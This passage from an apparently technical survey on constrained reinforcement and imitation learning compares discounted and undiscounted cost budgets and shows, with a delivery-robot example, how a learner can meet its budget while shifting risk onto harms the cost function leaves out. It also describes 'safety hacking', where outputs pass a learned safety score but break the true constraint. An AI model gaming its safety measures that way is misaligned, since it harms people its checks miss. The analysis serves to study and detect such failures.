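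| Costs 20 after 200 steps | 20 | 2.7 |

Only the second policy meets a discounted budget of 3, and only the first meets an undiscounted budget of 10. No conversion factor can make the two budgets equivalent, because discounting changes which policy looks safer.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* applies its limit of 25 to discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, that limit would allow a steady cost to reach an undiscounted total of 250 over 1,000 steps. *SaFormer* (2023), which learns from recorded data, reports that all the competing methods failed to meet its undiscounted limits.

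CCIL updates its multiplier λ using undiscounted cost but computes its cost advantages with a discount factor of 0.995. If an action causes a crash 500 steps later, the crash counts in full in the update to λ, but at only about 8% when the policy learns from that action. The multiplier may therefore keep rising while the policy largely fails to correct the early mistake.

Discounting also weakens limits on the probability of an unsafe run. If the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most δ, then the probability that a run contains an unsafe step is also at most δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this link to turn a cost budget into a probability limit. With discounting, an unsafe step at the end of a run of length T counts for only γ^T, so an exact guarantee needs a budget of δγ^T. For γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, that budget is about 23,000 times smaller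 than δ.

### Harms the cost function leaves out

A budget limits only the harms that the cost function counts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an objective covering one aspect of an environment may imply indifference to the rest. A constraint can make this worse by pushing the learner towards harms that the cost function leaves out.

Suppose the delivery robot has a third route, along a crowded pavement. The designer charges 10 for the short route but nothing for the pavement. The expert takes the short route in 80% of runs and each of the others in 10%. With a budget of 3, the closest permitted learner under either KL divergence behaves as follows:

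| Route | Charged cost | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 80% | 30% |
| Pavement | 0 | 10% | 35% |
| Long | 0 | 10% | 35% |

The charged cost falls from 8 to 3, which meets the budget, but the robot uses the pavement three and a half times as often. If each pavement run does harm equivalent to a cost of 30, the total harm rises from 11 to 13.5.

Imitation gives some protection here. Minimising cost alone would not favour the long route over the pavement, but the imitator uses the two in the same ratio as the expert. If the expert never used the pavement, KL(learner‖expert) would rule it out. But this protection depends on the expert's behaviour and on what is recorded in the learner's data.

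In an example from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a box blocks an agent's way to a goal, and the agent earns reward only for reaching the goal. A separate performance score deducts 5 if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, where nobody can move it back. An imitator could learn to move the box carefully from an expert who does so, if the recorded states include the box's position. Otherwise, the discriminator could detect the damage only through differences in the agent's movements.

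*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for an output that passes a learned safety score but breaks the true constraint. The costs that SafeMIL and OSIL learn from labelled runs could also miss violations of the true constraint, especially in behaviour that the labels don't cover.

A designer can check for displaced risk by comparing how often the expert and the learner do things that are not included in the cost function. In the pavement example, 100 runs would be enough to detect the rise from 10% to 35%, which would not appear in the measured cost.
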